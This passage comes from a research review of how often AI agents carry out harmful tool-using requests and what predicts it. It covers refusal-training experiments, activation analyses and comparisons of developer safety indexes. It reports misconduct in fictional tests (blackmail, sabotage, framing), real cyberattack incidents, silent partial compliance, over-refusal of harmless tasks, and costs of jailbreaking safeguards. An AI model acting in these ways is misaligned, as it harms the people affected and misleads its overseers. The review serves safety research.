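| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |

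Making the tools visible alone lowered every model's refusal rate and accounted for 35 to 88% of the eventual drop. A prompt that encouraged tool use without providing any tools had little effect.

All eight models have public weights, yet their refusal rates with tools differ by up to 70 points. The developer is not a much better predictor, since Meta's two Llama models, from the same generation, are 51 points apart. Llama 3.1 8B's low refusal rate suggests that it had the lowest harm score in Wang and colleagues' AgentHarm rerun because it failed at the tasks, not because it refused them.

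The drop could mean that tools stop a model from detecting harm. To check, the researchers recorded each model's internal activity just before the first word of its reply. They averaged the activity separately for harmful and harmless requests, and called the difference between the two averages the "harm direction". The strength of a new request's harm signal is how far its activity lies along that direction.

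The harm signal was still there when the models had tools. A direction calculated from chat alone separated harmful from harmless requests with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.91 when the models had tools, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the signal had to be stronger before the models refused. Suppose a model refuses when the signal is above 2 out of 10 in chat, but only above 6 with tools. In chat, it would refuse a request that scores 4, but as an agent it would carry it out. In the real models, refusal rates fell most for the third of harmful requests with the weakest signal, where they were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools.

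The two settings also rely on partly different neurons. In seven of the eight models, switching off the neurons that contributed most to the harm signal in chat weakened the signal in chat more than switching off those that contributed most with tools. The reverse was true with tools. The method does not suit the eighth model, gpt-oss-20b, which has a different design. Training on chat may therefore strengthen a mechanism that an agent only partly uses. The researchers can't tell which stage of training created the difference. They also used a language model to judge compliance in chat but a program to detect the relevant tool calls, so part of the gap in compliance may come from the measurement.

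Nawal and colleagues found a similar split. When a model fetched a page for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn 33.6% of the time. When they artificially strengthened the activity linked to written refusals, harmful fetches fell by 71 points in Mistral Nemo but rose by 12 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Fetching a page is a mild action, and an agent could have a good reason to read one before refusing. Still, a developer who checks only the written reply can miss what the agent did.

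They also tested which part of a request most affects the fetch rate. A request such as "explain step by step how to produce" a drug has a topic, an operation and a degree of detail. Replacing the operation with something neutral changed the fetch rate by 19 points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. The operation also had the largest effect in three closed models. Training a model to avoid dangerous topics may therefore affect compliance less than training it on examples that contrast harmful and harmless uses of the same topic.

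### Adding harmful agent tasks to the training data

The most direct remedy is to train the agent on the kind of task it should refuse. In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) started from 240 abstract sequences of actions that could serve a harmful purpose, such as searching the web and then managing files. They gave each action several simulated tools and had language models write harmful requests that would need those tools. They also had the models write harmless requests from the same sequences, along with borderline ones such as legitimate security testing. Because both kinds of request use the same tools, a model can't do well by refusing whenever it sees, say, an email tool.

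Zhang and colleagues trained three small open-weight models on 18,749 examples and ran AgentHarm before and after training. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the refusals in the training set, and Mistral Large carried out the harmless tasks to provide examples of good work. The set also included some ordinary tool tasks from two public datasets.

| Model | Refused, harmful tasks | Harm score | Score on harmless tasks | Refused, harmless tasks |
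|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.0% → 79.5% | 67.4% → 10.5% | 69.1% → 63.3% | 0.0% → 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 41.9% → 6.7% | 53.4% → 64.2% | 0.0% → 5.7% |
| Functionary Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 21.7% → 5.5% | 45.9% → 53.5% | 0.6% → 12.5% |

After training, all three refused about as often as Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused 86.4% of the harmful tasks. The other two closed models in the same test, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, refused 18.2% and 9.1%.

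The refusals came from the harmful examples. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen without them, its harm score returned almost to its original level. When they left out the harmless examples instead, Qwen refused more harmless tasks, and its score on those tasks fell from 64% to around 35%. An instruction to refuse harmful requests was a poor substitute for training. It raised Ministral's refusal rate only from 0.0% to 0.6%.

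These gains may be smaller outside AgentHarm. Zhang and colleagues tested only on that benchmark, which, like the training set, consists of written requests for simulated tools. A model could have learned to recognize this style of request without becoming much more cautious on a real website.

Later methods train on whole sequences of actions. According to *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), one of them teaches the agent to ask the user to confirm a sensitive action, in addition to acting or refusing. Another, FATE, turns the model's own failures into corrected examples. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), FATE cut harmful compliance from 64–78% to 9–16% in five of AgentHarm's categories. It helped much less against prompt injection, where the attack success rate fell from 77–88% to 50–59%.

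*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) rejects refusal training altogether. It argues that no amount of such training can make an agent's actions safe, because the harm in an action depends on what the user has authorized, which the text of a request does not reveal. It also argues that refusal training ruins an agent's ability to do ordinary multi-step work, and that software outside the model should limit what the agent may do.

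The first argument is strong for ambiguous cases, such as a request to test a website's security, where an agent can't check who gave permission, but much weaker for plainly harmful requests. A user who tells an agent to send phishing emails has authorized every step, so limits based on the user's authority would let the agent continue. The models that Nawal and colleagues damaged give the second argument some support, but two of the three models in *AgentAlign* became better at harmless tasks. The results may differ because *AgentAlign* included thousands of examples of harmless tool use.

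### Training for skill with no safety data

Companies often train a model on examples of successful agent work to make it better at using a browser or writing code. These examples contain no harmful content and no refusals. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained three open-weight and two closed models this way and tested them on harmful tasks.

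| Model | Weights | Type of task | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | Web | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4 9B | Open | Web | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Open | Web | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | Code | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4 9B | Open | Code | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Open | Code | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
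| GPT-4o mini | Closed | Code | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Closed | Code | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, whether its weights were open or closed. Hahm and colleagues could train the closed models because their developers offer training as a service. All five models refused fewer code tasks after training, but only Llama refused fewer web tasks. GLM and Qwen completed far more harmful web tasks while refusing slightly more of them, so they must have become more competent rather than more willing. The web percentages are all multiples of 1/63, so the test probably had 63 tasks. If so, GLM refused only one more task than before.

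Greater skill and fewer refusals both contributed to Llama's web results. Assuming no refused task counts as completed, Llama completed 35% of the tasks it accepted before training and 67% afterwards. If its refusal rate had stayed at 32%, greater skill alone would have raised harmful completions from 24% to 46%. The fall in refusals alone would have raised them to 32%. By this rough estimate, skill accounts for 22 to 30 of the 38 extra points, depending on which change is counted first.

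Hahm and colleagues traced the lost refusals to the first words of the reply. Before training, all of Llama's refusals on web tasks began with "I cannot". After training, words that start a task became much more probable in that position. When they forced every reply to begin with "I can't", the trained model refused all the harmful web tasks, so training had not removed its ability to refuse. This fits with Arena's finding that agents that begin with text rarely go on to comply. But forcing the opening does not solve the problem, because it also cut Llama's success on harmless web tasks from 22% to 10%, and it raised refusals on code tasks only to 11%.

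Skill training can also affect what a model does unasked. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on harmless examples of tool use raised its rate of leaking information in a fictional scenario from 4.6% to 15.5%. Effects like these could explain why DeepSeek's newer model was less cautious in *AgentAbstain*, though nobody has tested that explanation.

### Training a model to reason before acting

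A developer can also train a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The best-known method is deliberative alignment, which *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) traces to Guan and colleagues in 2024. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), the training data comes from a strong reasoning model, which receives a request with the relevant safety policies and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A reward model discards the poor examples. The developer then trains a model on the rest, so that it learns to recall the right policy and reason about it without being shown the text.

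*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment on agents, in which a model is trained to make a safety check before it acts, without a written policy. Under this method, called MOSAIC, the agent writes a plan at each step and may add a check of, for example, whether the action is harmful or irreversible. It then calls either an ordinary tool or a refusal tool, which ends the task and gives a reason.

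MOSAIC uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts each training task four times, and a language model compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt gets 1 point for each win and half a point for each tie, so its score runs from 0 to 3, with smaller adjustments for format and length. Training then favours the attempts that score above the average of the four. If each attempt were instead judged only "appropriate" or "inappropriate", the model would learn nothing from a task when all four attempts got the same verdict.

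The training tasks came from *Agent-SafetyBench*, and AgentHarm served as one of the tests. Qwen 2.5 7B's harm score on AgentHarm fell from 18% to 9%, and its refusal rate rose to 87%. Microsoft's Phi-4, which was already cautious, became more useful on harmless tasks and somewhat less safe. *AgentAlign* also trained Qwen 2.5 7B, reducing its harm score from 42% to 7% and getting it to refuse 86% of the tasks. The two methods produced similar final scores, but their improvements are not comparable because the untrained model started from such different harm scores. The two research groups evidently set up the test differently.

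Some of the benefit of checking first may not require training. Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same instructions and refusal tool without changing their weights, and GPT-4o's harm score dropped from 31% to 7%. Both models then refused over 90% of the harmful tasks, but also 19 to 24% of the harmless ones. Agarwal and colleagues report that both models' refusal rates were zero beforehand, which is hard to reconcile with the 47% that GPT-4o refused in Princeton's rerun. They may have missed refusals written as ordinary text, so the harm score is the better measure of the improvement.

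### Teaching reasons instead of cases

Kutasov and colleagues studied whether a model learns more from good behaviour or from the reasons for it. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. No user asks for the harm in these tests, so the results are only indirect evidence of how often the model complies with harmful requests. The table shows the model's average rate of misbehaviour after different kinds of extra training. A token is a word or part of a word.

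| Extra training | Amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training the model on thousands of near-copies of the test, all showing good behaviour, helped surprisingly little. Adding reasons for the behaviour helped a great deal. Examples of an AI giving advice worked just as well with a fraction of the text, although they contained no tools and the AI faced no temptation itself. The quality of these examples mattered more than their number. Claude had revised each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave and why, and without that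 revision the misconduct rate was 19%.

Training on advice also carried over better to unfamiliar situations. A model trained on dilemmas similar to the test's did well on the test but hardly improved in a broader automated audit, where the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model it had trained on such dilemmas. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Gains from training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

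Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic seven months later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned incidents in which Claude aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems.

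The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues compared training methods and found that some carry over much further than others, while Lindsey described how far they carry over in practice. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. A developer's statement that it teaches its models good values is therefore a poor predictor of how often they will carry out harmful agent tasks, unless someone has also tested them on such tasks.

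### What the experiments imply about openness

After *AgentAlign* training, the refusal rates of three open-weight models rose from 0–53% to 80–89%. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose weights are private, completed more harmful tasks after a round of skill training. Whether a model's weights are public therefore does not determine how often the version its developer releases complies with harmful requests.

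The experiments show that training could produce a gap as wide as the 41 points in Arena's test, but only the developers know whether differences in training caused the differences between released models. Most of the models in these experiments had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the same training might have a smaller or larger effect on a flagship model.

The experiments also don't show that developers of open-weight models do this safety training themselves. Mistral released Ministral 8B with a refusal rate of zero on AgentHarm, and outside researchers raised it to 80%. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Zhang and colleagues have published their training set and safety training can be very cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten kinds of failure,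 including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Each training run took about 30 minutes on a single processor, and the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. A developer that ships a highly compliant agent may never have tested it on harmful tasks, or may have decided that refusals would make it less useful to customers.

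## Can developer safety practice be measured well enough to predict anything?

Existing public measures of developer safety practice are not yet good enough to predict whether an agent carries out harmful requests. In December 2024 Meta had the lowest safety grade of six companies, although its models had the lowest average harm score of any developer in AgentHarm. Grades from 2026 match agents' behaviour better than the 2024 grades did, and better than openness does. But forecasts that used either the grades or openness would still have been less accurate than forecasts that ignored both.

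A developer's name doesn't help predict how a new developer's model will behave, so testing the practice hypothesis requires a measure of safety practice that is available before anyone tests the model. Possible measures are safety indexes, the documents and test results a developer publishes, the defences it runs around its models, and the effort it puts into safety.

### Safety indexes and ratings

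The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, is the most detailed index. It covers nine companies with 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Staff at the institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best, and each expert decided how to weight the indicators. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, on a scale from 0 to 4.3. Anthropic scored highest, at 2.66, and Mistral lowest, at 0.33.

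The top of the ranking is stable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also led in the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Further down, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth within six months, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. During that time, Meta published a more detailed safety framework and xAI stopped answering the survey. A forecast for a company in the lower half therefore depends on which edition the forecaster used.

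SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates only how well a company's published framework identifies risks, sets thresholds, plans safeguards and assigns responsibility. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators in its own safety frameworks domain, so the two ratings are not independent, but they still disagree. In an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. These scores put Meta slightly ahead of Google, while the institute's reviewers have put Google well ahead of Meta in all three editions discussed here.

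### The 2024 grades against AgentHarm

The institute published the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) two months after AgentHarm came out. AgentHarm tested models from four of the six companies the index graded, so we can check whether the companies with better grades had agents that complied with fewer harmful requests.

A rank correlation does this by comparing two orderings. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. In the table, rank 1 is the best grade or the lowest harm score, and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. Google and Anthropic have the same harm score after rounding, so they share second and third place.

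| Developer | Index score | Rank | Average harm score | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 1 | 15% | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Google | 1.55 | 2 | 15% | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 3 | 58% | 4 | 1 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 4 | 7% | 1 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 12.5. With n companies, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 12.5) / (4 × 15) = −0.25.

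This formula is slightly inaccurate when there are ties, and the exact value is −0.32. If anything, companies with better grades had agents that were more compliant with harmful requests.

Four companies are far too few to conclude that, though. They can be ranked in only 24 orders, so a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24. The correlation is negative only because of Meta; without Meta, it is 0.87. Mistral's models had by far the highest harm scores, but the institute did not grade the company in 2024. If reviewers had put Mistral last, as they did in 2026, the correlation would have been about 0.4. The correlation for the four graded companies is also 0.4 if the harm scores come from Wang and colleagues' rerun of AgentHarm instead of the original test.

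### Why a governance grade can miss a training result

Meta's low grade came mostly from criticisms of the company that may be fair but have little to do with how Llama responds to harmful requests, such as one for a phishing email. Meta scored 0 for transparency and communication, where reviewers objected to its lobbying against safety laws and to its leaders' dismissal of extreme risks. It scored 0.17 for existential safety because it had no plan for controlling very advanced AI, and 0.35 for safety frameworks because it had not yet published one.

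Refusal training has little effect on the grade. If reviewers had given Meta 2.83 for current harms, the same as Anthropic, instead of 1.18, Meta's overall score would have risen by a sixth of the difference, to about 0.93, and it would have moved from sixth place to fifth.

Openness also counted directly against Meta, which reviewers criticised for publishing its weights because people can then remove the safeguards. That concern is reasonable for modified models, but including it makes the grade a poor measure of how the model behaves as shipped. It also mixes the two predictors, since openness could account for part of any predictive power the index had.

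The reviewers did have evidence about behaviour, including three tests that covered all four companies.

| Evidence in the 2024 index | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | Rank correlation with AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, AIR-Bench | 92.7% | 82.2% | 63.0% | 58.7% | −0.32 |
| Violations, Scale AI's SEAL test | 16 | 8 | 67 | 10 | 0.63 |
| Successful attacks, Gray Swan's arena | 1.5% | 1.3% | 4.1% | 1.9% | 0.32 |

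AIR-Bench consists of 5,694 chat prompts in 314 categories of risk drawn from regulations and company policies. Llama 3.1 405B refused these prompts least often of the four models, yet it refused about nine in ten of AgentHarm's tasks. AIR-Bench covers much more than crime, so Meta may have trained Llama to refuse plainly criminal requests and to answer many others that a company policy might forbid. Rankings on the SEAL test, which measures resistance to adversarial prompts, were much closer to those on AgentHarm. But four companies are too few to justify adopting SEAL as a predictor, especially when it was picked as the best of three tests.

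### The 2026 grades against newer tests

The July 2026 index has more companies in common with later tests. Seven of its nine companies have models in the AgentHarm rerun by Wang and colleagues, and five have models in *AgentAbstain*, which covers newer models but mostly measures caution rather than refusal.

| Developer | Index score, July 2026 | Average harm score, AgentHarm rerun | Held back correctly, *AgentAbstain* |
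|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 19.0% | 70.3% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 48.7% | 60.9% |
| Google | 2.01 | 38.0% | 54.5% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 31.3% | |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | | 61.8% |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 40.0% | |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 39.0% | 47.5% |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 72.3% | |

Better grades now go with better behaviour, with rank correlations of 0.57 for the AgentHarm rerun and 0.70 for *AgentAbstain*. Labelling each company open or closed, according to most of its models in the test, gives a correlation of only 0.29 in both cases, although the highest a two-way label could reach here is 0.87.

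Chance alone would produce a correlation as high as the index's about one time in ten for the rerun and one time in nine for *AgentAbstain*. The results also depend on which companies are included. In the rerun, the correlation falls to 0.31 without Mistral and rises to 0.89 without OpenAI.

Ranking companies well also doesn't guarantee that the index predicts their results well. To test its predictions, one can leave out one company at a time, fit a straight line to the other companies' grades and results, and use that line to predict the missing company's result from its grade. The table compares the average error of this method with the average errors from simply guessing the mean result of all the other companies, or of only those in the same group (open or closed).

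| Average error when guessing from | AgentHarm rerun, 7 developers | *AgentAbstain*, 5 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Index score | 16 points | 9 points |
| Openness | 17 points | 11 points |
| Neither | 13 points | 8 points |

The index predicts slightly better than openness in both tests, but a forecaster using neither would have made smaller errors. The largest errors in the rerun are for OpenAI and Mistral. OpenAI had a high grade but its models were quite compliant, and Mistral's models were much more compliant than even the lowest grade would suggest.

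These figures may overstate how well the index predicts. It uses evidence up to June 2026, but the models in the rerun came out in 2024 and 2025, so the companies had a year or more to change between releasing the models and being graded.

The grades are hard to separate from openness as well. The top three companies keep their flagship models closed, and four of the bottom five are Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all publish weights. xAI is the informative exception because it scored only 0.65 but keeps its flagship models closed. Its Grok 4.7 cheated in half of its runs in Gray Swan's test, more often than any of the four open-weight models there, so in that case the index would have been a better guide than openness.

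### Grades that already include test scores

A company's grade can appear to predict how its models behave because the grade already includes measurements of that behaviour. In the 2026 index, four of the nine indicators for current harms are benchmark results, including AIR-Bench and a set of tests from the Center for AI Safety that covers misuse and refusals. If a company's models did well on those benchmarks, its grade would go up, and the models would probably do well on a similar test too. A forecaster could then use the benchmark results directly instead of the index.

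This problem is small here. The safety frameworks domain contains no test scores, and its grades alone have a rank correlation of 0.52 with the AgentHarm rerun, compared with 0.57 for the full index. With *AgentAbstain*, the correlation is 0.70 for both. Leaving out the current harms domain would not have changed the order of the four companies in 2024 either.

Recalculating the scores can't remove the influence of what the reviewers already knew. The Future of Life Institute encouraged its 2024 reviewers to draw on their own insights as well as the evidence it supplied, so an expert who has seen a company's chatbot misbehave may give the company lower scores in every domain.

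### Published frameworks and published tests

A simpler measure is whether a developer has published its commitments in a safety framework. Anyone can check this without a panel before a model comes out.

According to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 evidence, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have safety frameworks, while Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral do not. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, names twelve developers with frameworks in its slightly older *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adding Amazon and Nvidia, among others. In the AgentHarm rerun, the five developers with a framework average 32% and the three without one average 50%. This 18-point gap is wider than the 13-point gap between open and closed developers, but the two groupings differ only in where they place Meta. Meta had no framework when it released Llama 3.1, so a forecaster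 at the time would have grouped it with the developers without one.

Frameworks also fail to predict behavior in cases where openness can't help. Arena's December 2026 test has reported results for three developers, Thinking Machines, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. None is on METR's list, yet their models range from the least compliant of the 15 to the most compliant, 41 points apart. Nvidia is on the list, but its Nemotron Super refused only 3% of the simplest web attack tasks. The institute's reviewers say xAI's framework has no procedure that ties a breached threshold to a release decision. The institute concludes that leaders' reassuring messages make stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

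Z.ai's GLM-5.2 seems to support the measure. Z.ai published no safety framework for it, and the model refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. But these tasks can have legitimate uses. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 openly malicious hacking requests in chat, it refused most of them. Z.ai also helped Concordia AI write a general risk framework for open-weight developers in 2026. Whether that counts as "having a framework" depends on whether the measure is meant to show interest in safety or a commitment about a particular model.

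Published results on agent misuse would be more relevant than a framework. A developer that reports how often its model refuses harmful tasks involving tools has at least run the test and had a chance to fix what it found. Few developers seem to publish such figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that almost all leading developers report capability benchmarks, but responsible-AI benchmarking "is not keeping up". Even OpenAI's detailed model card for gpt-oss gives no refusal rates for harmful tasks involving tools.

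The tests that developers do publish often don't measure how often the released model refuses harmful requests. To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the leading companies test a version without refusals, because refusals would hide what the model can do. This is good practice, and it earns credit in the risk assessment domain of the index.

### Defences that the provider runs

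FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard comes closest to a fair test of whether the index can predict anything. FAR.AI ran the same tests on four closed models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get past the safeguards reliably. It counted an attack as reliable if one method worked on more than three quarters of the dangerous requests in an area such as chemical weapons or hacking.

| Model | Developer's index score, July 2026 | Estimated cost of getting past the safeguards |
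|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.66 | Over $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.28 | Over $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.01 | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.65 | $58 |

All four models are closed, so openness can't explain the more than hundredfold difference between them. The index ranked the companies in the right order, and its reviewers had received their evidence eight weeks before FAR.AI published. An order that fits this well would occur by chance one time in 12.

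The index did not predict how large the differences would be. Google's index score is only 12% below OpenAI's, but breaking Gemini's safeguards cost less than 1/45 of FAR.AI's minimum estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result placed Google's model with xAI's, which the grades alone would not have suggested.

FAR.AI writes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that every weakness it found has a known defence, and that other developers already use those defences. A forecaster could therefore measure a provider's practice directly, by listing which of these defences it uses, and base a prediction on the list. But the prediction would be about resistance to attack, and FAR.AI did not test how agents respond to direct requests. It would also apply only to people who use the provider's service.

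### Effort and spending

The most authoritative statement in favour of the practice hypothesis comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested more than 30 leading models and worked with the largest developers on their safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to "the effort and resource invested in developing, testing, and deploying defences".

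Part of the argument is that capability alone explains little of how well models resist attacks. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition, and found that the scores accounted for about 10% of the variance in resistance (R² = 0.097). It also found large differences between models of similar age. Its experts needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Between the two releases, several companies had added new training methods and real-time monitoring.

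Ruling out capability doesn't prove that effort is the cause. The institute publishes no measure of effort, so outsiders can't check the claim or use it to predict anything. Its staff may have seen how much work went into each system, but inferring effort from the strength of the safeguards is circular. The finding also concerns attacks, and the institute writes only that strength "appears" to depend on effort.

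The institute's findings also suggest that a single grade for each company is too coarse. Companies choose which of their models get the strongest protection. They also defend against some kinds of misuse much better than others, and biological misuse is among the best defended, so a model could be very hard to misuse for biology and still help with a scam.

Public figures on safety spending, an obvious measure of effort, are missing. None of the 37 indicators in the 2026 index measures spending, and the Future of Life Institute says companies rarely disclose even what they invest in protecting their model weights. The institute also can't verify what companies do report, or always tell a company with poor practices from one that merely publishes little.

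A total for safety spending might not predict much anyway. It would combine research on future risks, content moderation, security staff and refusal training, and only refusal training changes how a downloaded model responds to a harmful request. *AgentAlign* raised the refusal rates of three small models to at least 80% with under 19,000 training examples, and the cost of that training would be a tiny part of a large company's budget. In its survey, the institute could learn more by asking whether the developer trained the model to refuse harmful tool use and what its refusal rate was before release.

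## What else could explain the differences: capability, type of request, or the software around the model?

Changing the software around a model can cut its refusal rate by 80 percentage points, and changing the type of request can raise its compliance by more than 70 points. But neither effect explains why Mistral's models had so much higher harm scores than Meta's in AgentHarm, because all the models got the same tasks in the same test. Differences in capability could explain such a gap, but capability predicts harm scores no better than openness does.

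### How skill inflates or hides harm

An agent's harm score on AgentHarm depends on both its willingness to carry out harmful requests and its skill. Dividing that score by the agent's score on AgentHarm's harmless tasks roughly corrects for skill, giving the fraction of its skill that the agent applied to harmful requests.

In Princeton's rerun, this correction changes the order of the models. Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest harm score of the six, but its fraction is 28% (7.5 / 27.0), which puts it fourth behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet (15%), o1 (18%) and o1-mini (25%). GPT-4o's skill raised its harm score. Its fraction is 56%, and an equally willing agent with Llama's skill would have had a harm score of about 15% instead of 46.6%.

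*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) ran 176 AgentHarm tasks on eight newer models. The table shows seven of these models. The last column is the harm score divided by the share of tasks the model did not refuse.

| Model | Weights | Harm score | Refused, harmful tasks | Average grade when not refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 51.8% | 35.2% | 80% |
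| DeepSeek 3.2 | Open | 38.9% | 47.7% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 23.3% | 61.9% | 61% |
| GPT-5 mini | Closed | 16.0% | 44.3% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 10.2% | 88.6% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 10.1% | 48.9% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 5.5% | 94.3% | 96% |

The two Claude figures in the last column are probably too high. The grader counts a task as refused if the agent refuses at any point, and an agent can earn points before refusing.

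Refusal rates alone would understate the difference between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek 3.2, which refused almost equally often even though DeepSeek's harm score was nearly four times as high. GPT-5.2 did not lack skill, since it averaged about 70% on the harmless tasks it accepted, compared with 20% on the harmful ones. It probably stopped partway through many harmful tasks, or left out the worst steps, without writing anything the grader recognised as a refusal. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a GPT model, which partly complied with 53% of 49 hazardous tasks and fully complied with 22%.

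Across all eight of Yildirim's models, the developer accounts for 75% of the variance in harm scores (43% expected by chance) and openness for 20% (14% by chance). The 20% figure is weak evidence about openness because only one of the models has open weights, but a closed model had the highest harm score.

### Do more capable models refuse more?

In AgentHarm's original comparison, the more capable GPT-4o refused more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but refusals did not rise with capability in the Llama family. Yildirim's results seem to support capability as an explanation more strongly. Gemini 3 Pro refused 27 points more often than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 6 points more often than Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.2 refused 5 points more often than GPT-5 mini.

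Which company made the model mattered more than its size. Haiku 4.5, a small model, refused far more often than GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. Larger open-weight models don't consistently refuse more, either. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* found that, with tools, the larger Llama model refused more than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models refused less.

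The AgentHarm rerun by Wang and colleagues allows a more direct test because it lists each model's score on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam. A straight-line fit to the 18 pairs of GPQA and harm scores accounts for 2% of the variance in harm, less than the 6% expected by chance. Openness accounts for 5% and the developer for 62%. For the 14 models that share a developer with another model, predictions from GPQA miss by 21 points on average. This is no better than using openness or no predictor, and worse than the 14-point average miss when using the developer.

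Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x22B had similar GPQA scores (30% and 33%) but very different harm scores (11% and 76%). The best model on GPQA, o3-mini, had a harm score of 23%, about the same as Amazon's much weaker Nova Lite.

Capable models could still refuse more often but do more damage when they accept, and the two effects could cancel out in these harm scores. Chat tests largely avoid this problem because they need no skill with tools. Wang and colleagues ran their chat test of forbidden questions on 41 models and found a rank correlation of 0.34 between knowledge and safety, or about 12% of the variance in ranks. In their fictional scenarios about blackmail and leaks, more knowledgeable models behaved slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.16.

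When calculated separately for each of six companies, these correlations were positive at some companies and negative at others, averaging 0.26 for the forbidden questions and −0.14 for the fictional scenarios. A company's most capable model is therefore not reliably its safest. In both tests, the developer was a much stronger predictor than knowledge.

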